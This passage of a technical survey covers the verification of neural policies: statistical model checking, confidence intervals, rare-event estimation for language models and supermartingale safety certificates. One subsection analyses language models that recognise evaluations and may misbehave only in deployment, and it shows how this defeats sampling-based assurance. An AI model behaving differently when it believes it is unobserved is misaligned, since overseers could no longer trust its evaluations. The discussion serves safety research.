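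According to Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini's survey, most established verification tools for neural networks check only single decisions, for example whether slightly wrong sensor readings could make a robot drive towards an obstacle. A policy can pass such a test at every step and still cause an accident because small errors add up. The survey found no standard benchmarks for checks over many steps, which makes it difficult to compare the methods' progress.

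### Policies with memory

Counting a policy's memory as part of the state multiplies the number of states. A sepsis policy that remembers the previous state as well as the current one could need up to 717², or about 514,000, states. For a recurrent network with 64 memory neurons, even splitting each neuron's value into just "high" and "low" gives 2⁶⁴ combinations.

One alternative is to unroll the recurrent network into a feedforward network, with one copy for each time step, and apply mixed-integer programming. Mazouni and colleagues note that an early tool of this type handled only a fixed number of steps and scaled poorly to larger problems.

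Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the share of a network's possible memory contents that would lead it to choose a bad action for a fixed observation, such as an obstacle straight ahead. They aim to count only memories that could arise from real experience. Calculating this share exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP, so their method, RNN-ProVe, uses sampling. It trains a classifier to recognise realistic memories from those the policy produces when it runs, then samples memories and counts the bad decisions, with a stated error and confidence.

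This method can handle networks that are too large for the exact methods, but it measures how much of the memory space leads to a bad action, not how often the agent enters that part of the space. Memories that make up 1% of the space could occur in half of all runs. The estimate therefore doesn't give the probability of an accident within a given number of steps, and it depends on how well the classifier works.

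Transformers, the networks behind current language models, raise two further problems that the survey lists as open. Their attention and softmax operations don't fit the linear constraints that describe simpler neurons, and their input is a history of varying length. COOL-MC avoids the first problem by only querying the model, but if the model's decisions depend on the whole conversation, each conversation is a separate state.

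## Statistical model checking of a driving policy, and the limits of sampling

COOL-MC has to visit every state a policy can reach, which limits the size of the models it can handle. Statistical model checking simulates runs instead, so it has to store only the current state and a count of the runs in which the property holds. Its answer can be wrong, with a probability the user chooses in advance.

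For a learned policy, the simulator gives the current state to the network, applies the action the network outputs, and draws the next state from the MDP. Statistical model checking with this simulator is called deep statistical model checking. Mazouni and colleagues point out that it treats the network as a black box but still requires a formal, executable model of the environment.

### A neural driver on Racetrack

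The method's developers tested it on Racetrack, originally a pen-and-paper game in which a car drives across a grid from a start line to a goal line. The state consists of the car's position and velocity. At each step the driver changes the horizontal and vertical speeds by −1, 0 or 1 each, which gives nine actions. The road is slippery, so each action fails with probability 0.2 and leaves the velocity unchanged. The car crashes if it leaves the grid or its path crosses a wall.

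The three maps, Barto-small, Barto-big and Ring, had separate networks. Each network had 15 inputs, including the distance to the nearest wall in eight directions, and two hidden layers of 64 neurons. It learned to predict the future reward of each action, and the car always took the action with the highest predicted reward. The policy was therefore deterministic, and all the randomness came from the road. Training gave a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 20 to 50 for a crash. With larger penalties, the cars learned to stand still or drive in circles.

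The developers started the car at speed zero in each cell of the map and estimated its chance of ever crashing and its chance of reaching the goal without a crash. The estimates had an error of at most 0.01 at 95% confidence. Each run was cut off after 10,000 steps.

On Barto-small, the crash probability was mostly below 0.1. On Barto-big and Ring, it was above 0.5 over significant parts of the map, even though these networks had the highest rewards in training. In a stress test on Barto-big, ice made actions fail half the time. The developers compared the network with the best possible driver, whose chances they computed with an exhaustive model checker. The network matched this driver only near the goal line, so the ice was not the only cause of its failures.

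The checks also found problems that the training curves did not show. Between 70,000 and 90,000 rounds of training on Barto-big, the average reward rose slightly, but the chance of reaching the goal from an area near the start fell below 0.25. On Ring, a network trained only from the start line never learned to drive the top part of the track. It had happened to find the bottom route first and kept to it.

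### How many runs an estimate needs

Each run is like a toss of a biased coin that comes up "crash" with an unknown probability p. After n independent runs, the observed share of crashes p̂ is the natural estimate. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often this estimate is far off:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

To keep this chance below δ, one needs

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error ε of 0.01 and a confidence of 95% (δ = 0.05), the required number of runs is 3.689 / 0.0002, or 18,445. Halving the error quadruples this number, while raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% only about doubles it.

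The formula depends only on the error and the confidence. More states or a larger network may change p, but the inequality holds for every p. The Racetrack results fit this. Making the grid up to five times finer increased the MDP to almost 150 million states but barely increased the number of runs per starting cell. The computing time per cell did increase, because the car needed more steps to cross the finer grid.

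A larger network also makes each run slower. The Racetrack networks took 1 to 4 milliseconds per decision. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) reports a 60-step simulation in which a language model controlled one of the agents. The statistical model checker needed 20 runs with or without the language model, but the 20 runs took 8,917 seconds with it and about 2 seconds without it. At the slower speed, 18,445 runs one after another would take about 95 days.

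Hoeffding's bound often requires more runs than necessary because it allows for the worst-case value of p. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval instead in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (2024). This interval contains every value of p that is reasonably consistent with the data. For 2 crashes in 100 runs, the upper end is the p at which 2 or fewer crashes would have a probability of 2.5%, and the lower end is the p at which 2 or more would have that probability.

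Many programs use the textbook Wald interval, p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), which treats the estimate as normally distributed. The three methods give these 95% intervals:

| Crashes in 100 runs | Wald | Hoeffding | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 0.136 | 0 to 0.036 |
| 2 | 0 to 0.047 | 0 to 0.156 | 0.002 to 0.070 |
| 50 | 0.402 to 0.598 | 0.364 to 0.636 | 0.398 to 0.602 |

The Wald interval is dangerous for safety work because it puts the crash risk at exactly zero whenever no crash is observed. If the true crash probability is 0.01, there is a 37% chance of this happening in 100 runs. Budde and colleagues call a method sound only if, for every value of the true probability p, its intervals contain p at least as often as the stated confidence level requires. Several popular methods meet this requirement only on average over all values of p, and many statistical model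 checkers use such methods.

### One failure in a million

Safety limits are often so low that the testers hope to see no failure at all. If each run fails with probability p, then n runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. One can reject every p for which this is below 0.05, so the 95% upper bound on p is

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. The bound is slightly lower than the Clopper-Pearson figure in the table because all 5% of the permitted error is on one side. If all 18,445 runs from a Racetrack cell reach the goal, the crash probability there is below about 0.00016 with 95% confidence. Certifying a rate below one in a million takes about 3 million clean runs, or about 1.5 trillion with Hoeffding's bound. Three million runs of the simulation with the language model would take more than 40 years.

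A policy also has to be much safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure rate is one in 2 million, it gets through 3 million runs without a failure only 22% of the time. At one in 10 million, it passes 74% of the time. A test that allows one failure needs about 4.7 million runs, but the tester has to choose it in advance. If the tester plans for 3 million clean runs and switches to the longer test after a failure, the policy gets two chances to pass, so the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

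### Stopping early

The same problem arises when an interval is computed after every run and sampling stops once it is narrow enough. Budde and colleagues explain that this is unsound even with Clopper-Pearson intervals, because the width of the interval depends on the estimate. The intervals are narrowest when p̂ is near 0 or 1. If the early runs happen to include too few crashes, the interval therefore becomes narrow enough too soon, and sampling stops before later runs can correct the estimate.

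One sound alternative is to fix the number of runs for the worst case, p̂ = 1/2. With Clopper-Pearson intervals and an error of 0.01, this takes about 9,700 runs, roughly half of what Hoeffding's bound requires. Another is to allocate part of the permitted error probability to a rough first estimate of the range containing p, and then calculate how many further runs are enough for values in that range.

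For threshold questions, the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945, can stop at any time. Suppose a car is acceptable if it crashes with probability 0.05 or less and unacceptable at 0.10 or more. The test tracks a ratio, starting at 1, that compares how well the two probabilities explain the data. Each crash multiplies the ratio by 0.10/0.05 = 2, and each safe run multiplies it by 0.90/0.95 ≈ 0.947. The tester rejects the car when the ratio reaches 20 and accepts it when the ratio falls to 1/20.

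The tester can reject the car after five crashes in a row or accept it after 56 safe runs in a row. If the true crash probability is 0.05, the expected value of the ratio after the next run equals its current value, since 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 = 1. A positive quantity with this property has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever growing to 20 times its starting value. The tester therefore wrongly rejects such a car with probability at most 5%, however often they check the ratio. The same argument, applied to the inverse of the ratio, bounds the probability of wrong acceptance.

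At a crash probability of 0.05, the test takes roughly 160 runs on average, while a fixed-length test with the same error rates needs almost 300. If the true probability is between 0.05 and 0.10, either verdict is possible and the test usually takes longer.

The number of runs needed on Racetrack also varied with the policy. Barely trained policies crashed almost every time and well-trained ones almost never did, so both were quick to check. Half-trained policies and a hand-written controller, which drove more riskily than the network, needed the most runs.

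### Many estimates at once

The 95% confidence applies to each estimate separately. The Barto-big map is 30 × 33 cells, so a complete heat map can contain up to 990 estimates, and about 50 of them could be wrong. To be 95% sure that every estimate is right, one can divide the permitted 5% error probability by the number of cells (the Bonferroni correction). Hoeffding's bound then requires about 52,900 runs per cell instead of 18,445.

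This correction makes it possible to test many policies as well as many starting points. If a user or an opponent also makes choices, the simulator needs a way to select them. Many tools pick at random, so their results describe a user who acts at random. *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) uses a method that tries many different opponents instead. Each strategy is represented by a 32-bit number. Whenever the strategy has to choose between k actions, the program combines this number with the current state, hashes the result, and uses the remainder after division by k to pick the action. The same number always gives the same action in the same state, so a complete strategy takes four bytes, however many states there are.

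Sampling strategies can show that a system is dangerous. If one of the sampled strategies causes harm with probability at least 0.3, then so does the most harmful strategy. D'Argenio and colleagues explain that this kind of sampling cannot give a corresponding upper bound in finite time, because the search may have missed the most harmful strategy. Suppose each strategy is a list of 20 moves, with 10 options for each move, and only one list causes an accident. After a billion random lists, the chance of having tried that one is one in 100 billion.

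The number of strategies is also a problem. A 32-bit number can identify at most about 4.3 billion strategies, but an opponent with two options in each of 100 states has about 10³⁰ deterministic ones. A learning algorithm can search them more efficiently. *The Modest State of Learning, Sampling, and Verifying Strategies*, by Hartmanns and Klauck, compares strategy sampling, deep learning and exhaustive model checking on Racetrack. Of these, only exhaustive model checking can show that no better strategy exists.

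### Runs that might never end

Sampling cannot directly measure risk over unlimited time, because every simulation has to stop. The Racetrack limit of 10,000 steps is long enough for a car that soon crashes or reaches the goal. But a policy with a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal move at each step would be certain to fail eventually, and simulations with the same limit would give a risk of about 1%.

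To settle an unbounded property, one has to know when a run has entered a set of states it can never leave. Budde and colleagues note that sampling can detect this if one knows a lower limit on the transition probabilities. If every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.01, and the set has an exit, a run that visits each state in the set 459 times would fail to take that exit with probability below 0.01. With a lower limit of one in a million, the same confidence requires about 4.6 million visits to each state.

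This test must store the states a run has visited, so it loses the low memory use that makes sampling attractive. It also works poorly for neural policies, because they give many actions tiny probabilities. Many standard verification models avoid the problem because every run ends in a single state that it cannot leave, such as "crashed" or "finished".

### Failures too rare to wait for

Language models answer so many questions that even a failure rate of one in a billion can matter. A rare trigger can also become common if attackers learn of it. If an input that causes a failure makes up one in a million test questions but becomes 10,000 times as frequent in use, the failure rate rises from 0.0001% to 1%. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) defined the problem of estimating such probabilities with far fewer runs than ordinary sampling needs.

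The experiments used small transformers with one, two and four layers. The inputs were random strings of about 20 to 35 tokens from eight sources, such as Python code or Spanish text, with each token drawn independently. The rare event was that a particular token became the model's most likely next token. Running each model on 2³² inputs (about 4.3 billion) gave the true probabilities. The test used tokens for which this event had a probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and each method could make 2¹⁶ model calls (65,536).

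Two of their methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution where the event is common and then corrects for the change. If p(x) is the original probability of input x and q(x) the new one, each sample in which the event occurs counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. Suppose a model fails only if two particular tokens both appear, each independently with probability 0.001, so the true failure rate is one in a million. Sampling each token with probability 0.5 instead makes a quarter of the runs fail. Each failure has weight (0.001/0.5)² = 0.000004, so the average over all runs is 0.25 × 0.000004, or one in a million.

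The estimate is correct on average for any q that covers all the failures, but a single estimate can still be badly wrong. If the model has a second trigger that q samples even less often than the original distribution does, almost every estimate will leave it out and be too low. Importance sampling therefore depends on finding the failures, which is the same task as searching for attacks.

Wu and Hilton's third method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), avoids this search. It records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs and splits each into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. QLD counts how many of these would produce the token. The resulting estimate is accurate only if the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. In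 the experiments, importance sampling gave better results than QLD, and both beat ordinary sampling.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested a new method that breaks the rare event into stages, using the same models and range of probabilities. The method scores each activation by the target token's lead over the strongest other token, which is negative until the target token ranks first. It starts with many activations, discards those with the lowest scores and replaces them with copies of the rest. It then moves the copies at random without letting their scores fall below the current cutoff. It repeats this with higher cutoffs until the target token ranks first. If it keeps a tenth of the activations at each of nine stages, the estimate is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion.

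Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, which is the most dangerous kind of error in a safety test. QLD avoided zeros but tended to estimate too high. Parulekar and Liu's new method was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from token to token. The spread of these errors ranged from 0.6 to 3.1 powers of ten across the estimators, or a factor of 4 to more than 1,000. QLD did best when Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates heavily, and their own method mostly did best when they penalised overestimates and underestimates equally.

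Even the "true" values are uncertain at this scale. An event with probability 10⁻⁹ occurs about four times in 2³² runs, and a Clopper-Pearson interval for four occurrences extends from about 0.25 × 10⁻⁹ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁹.

Parulekar and Liu state that their method estimates risk and does not certify safety. It samples from a fitted distribution of activations, which may differ from the real one, and some activations it finds may not correspond to any possible text. Nobody has tested it on large models, and producing a single token is very different from producing a harmful plan.

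Other work deals with complete answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to estimate the chance of a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. For short answers, one can also list the likely responses and add up their probabilities. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) draw all text from the original model but regularly shift effort towards unfinished answers that seem likely to lead to the rare event. They tested the method on small and large modern models.

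All methods of this kind need some signal that a run is getting closer to failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains why a perfect signal is unavailable. The ideal score for an unfinished answer is the probability that it will end in the rare event, but before the first word, this is the same probability the method is trying to estimate. Training a model to predict the score is also difficult, because ordinary runs contain hardly any examples of the event.

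### Models that can recognise a test

Every bound in this section applies only to runs drawn in the same way as the test runs. The Racetrack stress test broke this condition by changing the road. A language model might break it by behaving differently when it recognises a test.

Current models can often tell tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models a mixture of transcripts from both and asked which were which. They scored each model by how often it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three commercial developers scored higher than its predecessors.

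Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise tests, but not whether recognising a test changes their behaviour. The evidence on whether it does is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which strengthening or weakening a model's internal sense of being tested changed its safety-related behaviour, though the direction of the change differed between models. According to research cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested.

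A sampling guarantee weakens as a model gets better at distinguishing tests from real use. Suppose the model misbehaves with probability d when it classifies a situation as real use, and never when it classifies the situation as a test. If it misclassifies a fraction f of tests as real use, its failure rate in testing is f × d. After 3 million tests without a failure, f × d is below one in a million with 95% confidence, so d is below 0.000001/f.

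| Share of tests the model takes for real use | Bound on misbehaviour in real use |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1/100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1/10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 1/1,000,000 or less | None |

Nobody knows f for a given model, and it cannot be inferred from Li and colleagues' scores. A model that often confuses the two kinds of transcript might still misbehave only when it sees a sign of real use that no test contains. Its f would then be zero, and clean tests, however many, would give no assurance about deployment. One can formally state the property that a model behaves the same whether or not it is observed, but checking it requires runs that the model takes to be unobserved.

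Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution broad enough to give every real input at least a small probability, and then estimating how often the model does something catastrophic. If the inputs that trigger misbehaviour have a total probability of one in a billion under this distribution, ordinary sampling needs about 3 billion runs for a 95% chance of sampling one. A rare-event method might need far fewer, but current ones can be wrong by a factor of 1,000 even for single-token outputs of four-layer models.

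## Supermartingale certificates for systems that run without a time limit

A supermartingale certificate covers unlimited time, even in a system with infinitely many states. A simulation has to stop at some point, and Bacci and Parker's interval abstractions covered at most 20 steps. The certificate is a function that gives every state a number, which one can think of as the state's level of danger. If the number starts low, is high in every unsafe state and falls on average at each step, the system is unlikely ever to become unsafe.

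The delivery robot already has such a certificate. Its three bounds were 0.34 while working, 1 when unsafe and 0 when finished. Dividing them by 0.34 gives 1, 2.94 and 0, and the average after one step from "working" is 0.9994, slightly below the starting value of 1. In a continuous system, a formula or a neural network must replace this list of values.

### Reaching a target safely

Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, study systems in which the next state depends on the current state, the policy's action and random noise. They assume that the rule and the noise distribution are known. A continuous function V is a reach-avoid supermartingale for a probability p if it meets four conditions:

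- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 in every starting state.
- V is at least 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state.
- From every state outside the target where V is below 1/(1 − p), the average of V after one step is at most V − ε, for some fixed ε > 0.

If such a function exists, the system reaches the target with probability at least p without entering an unsafe state on the way.

Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control*, use a random walk that makes a good first example. A number x starts between 2 and 3, and each step changes it by a random amount, uniformly distributed between −2 and 1. If x ever exceeds 100, it stays where it is forever. Let the target be x ≤ 0 and the unsafe region x > 100, and take

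V(x) = (x + 2) / 5

V is at most 1 at the start and at least 20.4 in the unsafe region. On average, each step lowers x by 0.5 and so lowers V by 0.1. The step that reaches the target cannot take x below −2, so V stays non-negative. Since 20.4 is 1/(1 − 0.951), the walk reaches the target safely with probability at least 0.951.

The proof that these conditions are enough has five steps:

1. Stop the system as soon as it reaches the target or a state where V is at least 1/(1 − p). Until then it has not been in an unsafe state, because V is that high in all of them.
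2. The system stops with probability 1. V starts at no more than 1, loses at least ε per step on average and cannot fall below 0, so the expected number of steps is at most 1/ε. For the random walk, this is 10.
3. When the system stops, the average of V is at most 1, because V never rises on average before that.
4. Let q be the probability that the system stops with V at 1/(1 − p) or more. These runs alone contribute at least q/(1 − p) to the average, and the others cannot contribute a negative amount. So q/(1 − p) is at most 1, and q is at most 1 − p.
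5. All other runs stop in the target, so the system reaches it safely with probability at least p.

The sequential test for crashing cars relied on the same argument, with a ratio in place of V.

The guarantee ends once the system reaches the target. It also covers only the moments at which the policy acts, and a physical system could enter an unsafe state between them. Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2025), in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, address both gaps. They replace the average change in V over a step with a rate of change at each instant, which includes a term for the noise. They also require V to keep falling inside the target until it reaches a low level α. If V must climb back to a higher level β before the system can leave the target, the system stays there forever with probability at least 1 − α/β. For example, if α is 1 and β is 20, the probability is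 at least 0.95.

### One network proposes, a verifier checks

For most neural policies, nobody can guess a suitable certificate V, so Badings and colleagues train a second network to represent it, alternating between a learner and a verifier.

The learner trains V on randomly chosen states and penalises V wherever it violates a condition. The learner also adjusts the policy to make the conditions easier to meet, so the final certificate may be for a slightly different policy than the one reinforcement learning produced.

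The verifier has to show that the conditions hold at infinitely many states. It divides the state space into cells and checks the centre of each with a safety margin. The margin comes from Lipschitz constants, which limit how much a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. Suppose a state is at distance τ from the centre. Its action then differs by at most L_π × τ, where L_π is the policy's Lipschitz constant. With L_f for the system and L_V for the certificate, the value of V after one step differs by at most K × τ, where

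K = L_V × L_f × (L_π + 1)

The whole cell therefore passes if, at the centre,

average of V after one step < lowest V in the cell − K × τ

The verifier bounds the lowest V with interval arithmetic. To bound the average, it divides the possible noise into cells as well and uses the worst value within each.

For the random walk, V changes by 0.2 per unit of x, and K is also 0.2 because there is no policy. In a cell that extends τ to either side of its centre, the lowest V is 0.2τ below the central value, and the margin subtracts another 0.2τ. One step lowers V by 0.1 on average, so the check succeeds if 0.4τ is less than 0.1. About 200 cells are enough to cover the range from 0 to 100.

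If a cell fails, the verifier checks its centre without the margin. A finer grid can't remove a violation there, so the verifier sends counterexamples back to the learner. If the centre passes, the verifier splits the cell and checks the smaller cells. The loop ends when every cell passes or time runs out. If time runs out, the result is inconclusive, because failing to find a certificate doesn't prove that the policy is unsafe.

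### Why logarithms help

High safety requirements force the verifier to use a much finer grid. At p = 0.999999, V must be at most 1 at the start and at least 1,000,000 in the unsafe region. In the random walk, the start and the unsafe region are 97 units apart, so V must rise by more than 10,000 per unit somewhere. The verifier uses the steepest slope everywhere, including near the target, where V is small and falls only slightly.

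Badings and colleagues therefore train a network to represent the logarithm of V, which I will write U. At the start U must be at most 0, and in the unsafe region it must be at least ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8. For the random walk, one can use

U(x) = 0.15 × (x − 3)

U is a straight line that reaches 14.55 at x = 100. The check needs cells about 0.44 wide, so slightly more than 200 cells are enough for p = 0.999999, about as many as the simpler certificate needed for 0.951. Checking V = e^U directly with a single slope limit would require cells about 0.0000005 wide near the target.

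It isn't enough for U to fall on average. Suppose U is 2 and the next step takes it to 0 with probability 0.8 and to 8 with probability 0.2. Its average falls to 1.6, but the average of e^U rises from 7 to about 597. The condition on U is therefore

ln(average of e^U after one step) ≤ U − ε

This condition is stricter than requiring the average of U to fall. Badings and colleagues describe it as easier to satisfy, which appears to be a slip that doesn't affect their proofs.

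Badings and colleagues also tighten the Lipschitz constants. Finding a network's smallest valid constant is intractable, so verifiers usually multiply a bound for each layer. Their method instead weights each neuron by its influence on later layers and uses the shape of the ReLU function. For a small example network, the usual method gives 10 and theirs gives the exact value, 4.

### Benchmarks and failures

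The policies and certificates in the experiments were networks with three hidden layers of 128 neurons. Badings and colleagues ran each test with ten random seeds and a limit of 30 minutes, and counted it as failed if three or more runs timed out. The table gives the highest probability that each method verified, with the average time:

| Benchmark | State variables | Ordinary certificates | Logarithms and tighter constants |
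|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2 | 0.999 in 699 s | 0.999999 in 42 s |
| Linear system, harder layout | 2 | Failed at 0.8 | 0.999999 in 175 s |
| Pendulum | 2 | 0.8 in 721 s | 0.999999 in 137 s |
| Collision avoidance | 2 | 0.8 in 252 s | 0.999999 in 137 s |
| Triple integrator | 3 | Failed at 0.9 | 0.999999 in 454 s |
| Planar robot | 3 | Failed at 0.8 | 0.9999 in 400 s |

Most of the improvement comes from using logarithms. On the pendulum, logarithms without the tighter constants reached 0.999999, while the tighter constants alone reached at most 0.9.

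The method failed to verify a probability of 0.999999 for the planar robot. In preliminary tests with four state variables, it verified a probability of 0.9999 within 90 minutes, but only for five of the ten seeds. As with Bacci and Parker's regions, the main obstacle is that the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables.

The method was also sensitive to its settings. With policies from four other training algorithms, one group of settings often failed on the pendulum, and another failed on several policies trained for a million steps. Policies trained for longer tended to take longer to verify.

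### Properties of infinite runs

Some requirements have no final target. A warehouse robot might have to return to its charger again and again, or a server might have to recover from every fault. These requirements are ω-regular properties, as are reaching a target and avoiding danger forever. A property of infinite runs is ω-regular if a finite automaton that reads the run can recognise it by which automaton states recur forever. Every such property is a combination of conditions of the form "either A happens only finitely often, or B happens infinitely often", known as Streett pairs. For the server, A is a fault and B is a recovery. To verify an ω-regular property, we run the automaton alongside the system and treat the two as a single system.

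Henzinger and colleagues introduced the first supermartingale certificates for ω-regular properties that hold with a probability below 1. Their certificate consists of a safety function and a progress function. The safety function bounds the chance of reaching a state from which the property can no longer hold. The progress function must fall on average while the desired event isn't happening, and may rise by a limited amount when it happens. Because the progress function can't fall forever, the event must keep recurring unless the system leaves the safe region.

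For the random walk, their example property is that x ≤ 0 holds infinitely often, and the safety function is

S(x) = (5/16) × x − 9

S starts below −8 and falls by 5/32 on average in each step, and its possible changes in one step span a range of less than 1. By a standard inequality, the chance that S ever reaches 0 is at most e^(−8 × 8 × 5/32) = e^(−10), or about 0.000045. The program found a certificate for a probability of 0.9999 in 27 seconds. For six properties of this walk, the times ranged from 0.35 to 172 seconds. All the experiments used one-dimensional walks and straight-line functions.

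### When a certificate is sure to exist

The types of certificate described so far are incomplete, meaning that some systems have the property but no certificate of that type. Abate and Ichtchenko (2026) illustrate the problem with a casino that gives a gambler $1. The gambler wins or loses $1 on each toss of a fair coin. When in debt, the gambler may keep borrowing but has to play with a coin that favours the casino. With probability 1, the gambler eventually falls into debt and never gets out, but the expected time until a gambler with money first falls into debt is infinite. No non-negative function can fall by a fixed ε at every step until then, because the expected time would then be finite.

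Abate and Ichtchenko divide the proof for a Streett pair into three parts:

- A region I that the system probably never leaves.
- A region J inside I from which the chance of ever returning to A is at most some number below 1.
- A proof that from anywhere in I, the system eventually reaches B or J, or leaves I, with probability 1.

In the casino, A means the gambler has no debt, B never happens, I is the whole system, and J means the gambler is in debt. If the gambler wins 45% of the biased coin flips, a gambler who owes $1 gets out of debt with probability 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. The probability of getting out of debt ten times is at most about 0.13, and the probability of doing so infinitely often is 0.

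To prove that the gambler keeps falling back into debt, one can use a function that equals the gambler's wealth plus $1, or 0 when the gambler is in debt. This function never rises on average, and at each step it has an even chance of falling by 1. An existing theorem shows that these two properties are enough, even though the function doesn't fall on average while the coin is fair.

The completeness result assumes that the policy is fixed and that the transition probabilities don't change over time. If the property holds with probability 1, suitable regions always exist. If it holds with probability r, then for every δ > 0 there are regions that prove a probability of at least r − δ. Such regions exist for continuous systems too, but complete certificates are guaranteed to exist only for systems with countably many states, because the theorem about eventually reaching a region is complete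 only for those. Abate and Ichtchenko leave open continuous systems, systems in which someone still chooses actions, and how to find the certificates automatically.

### Value functions as certificates

Reinforcement learning already estimates a value function, which gives the expected total of future rewards from each state, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ for some discount factor γ below 1. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) prove in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* that, with suitable rewards, this function can serve as a certificate that an ω-regular property holds with probability 1. Their theorems also cover stochastic policies.

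One of their designs gives a reward of 1 in B and in every state from which the system will never visit A or B again. The certificate is

W = 1/(1 − γ) − value

In their example, a policy halves x at each step, with a little noise, until x settles between −1 and 1. From x = 100 this takes exactly seven steps. With γ = 0.99, W is 6.79 at the start and 5.85 one step later, and it reaches 0 when x settles.

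This design requires knowing which states the policy can never escape from. An alternative that needs only the specification rewards visits to B, penalises visits to A outside B, and discounts only at those visits. The reward must be large enough relative to the penalty, which in the same example means at least 8.4 times as large.

Both designs need a limit on how long the policy takes to make progress. For the alternative design, the expected number of visits to A before the next visit to B must stay below a fixed bound, and the casino fails this requirement. The theorems also concern the exact value function, but training only approximates it, so one still has to check the resulting certificate.

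Abate and colleagues tested both designs on a 20 × 20 grid with eight specifications. They calculated the values exactly by solving linear equations. The certificates were valid for exactly those policies that satisfied their specifications. They confirmed the results with the model checker PRISM. The tests don't show whether the approach works in continuous systems, where a network would have to approximate the values.

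### Reusing a certificate after a change

A certificate depends on the model, so a spill on the floor can invalidate it. Lutz, Spaan and Lukina (2025), in *VeRecycle*, show how to keep part of the guarantee when the change affects only a known region, even if nobody knows how the system now behaves there. Let m be the lowest value of V in the region. If m is at least 1, the old certificate still proves a probability of

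min(p, 1 − 1/m)

This is because we can count entering the region as a failure. The system can enter it only if V rises from 1 to at least m, which happens with probability at most 1/m. For example, if the random walk may now behave arbitrarily above x = 48, where V is 10, its guarantee drops from 0.951 to 0.9. Lutz and colleagues prove that the same certificate cannot give a higher guarantee that holds for every possible change in the region.

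The method was tested on a simulated robot in a warehouse with nine rooms. Each move between neighbouring rooms had its own policy and certificate, and multiplying the probabilities for each move gave a guarantee for the whole route. When the behaviour in one room became unknown, the guarantee for the original route fell to zero, but another route still had a guarantee of about 0.34.

Over seven such changes, the average guarantee for the best route was 0.38 with the recycled certificates and 0.20 with certificates trained from scratch. Training took about 15 minutes per certificate, roughly a thousand times as long as recycling. Refining the old certificates gave the best average, 0.42, and took longer than recycling but less time than training from scratch.

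### Checking, existence and search

Whether an algorithm can settle a question about certificates depends on the functions it allows:

| | Polynomials of a fixed degree | Neural networks of any size | All functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this certificate valid? | Decidable | Decidable if it is valid or invalid by some margin | No general method |
| Does a certificate exist? | Decidable | Semi-decidable, given a margin | Undecidable |
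| Can an algorithm always find one that exists? | Yes, at great cost | Yes, by trying all networks, given a margin | No |

The polynomial column applies when the system and the policy are also polynomial and the necessary averages of the noise are known. Each condition is then a statement about polynomial inequalities over the real numbers, and Alfred Tarski proved that one algorithm can decide all such statements. The claim that some coefficients satisfy the conditions in every state is also such a statement, so the algorithm can also decide whether a certificate of a given degree exists.

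Tarski's algorithm is far too slow for this purpose. Henzinger and colleagues instead convert the problem into a simpler one, which a solver can handle with polynomial memory when the degree is fixed. The conversion can miss valid certificates, so their program returns "Unknown" if it finds none.

The neural column assumes a bounded system that meets Badings and colleagues' conditions. If a candidate certificate satisfies every condition with some margin, checking it on a fine enough grid will confirm this. If it clearly violates a condition, the check will eventually find a grid point where it fails. Since networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, trying all networks with rational weights on ever finer grids will eventually find a certificate if one exists with a margin. The learner-verifier loop is much faster, but it isn't guaranteed to find a certificate even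 when one exists.

A computer program with unlimited memory is a Markov chain with countably many states in which every transition has probability 1. By Abate and Ichtchenko's theorem, a certificate that the program halts exists exactly when the program halts. No algorithm can therefore decide for every program whether such a certificate exists, because it would solve the halting problem.

A program that never halts also has a safety certificate if halting is treated as the unsafe event. One such certificate assigns 1 to every state from which the program would halt and 0 to all others. This function meets the conditions, but an algorithm that could compute it for every program would again solve the halting problem.

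## Checks on models estimated from data

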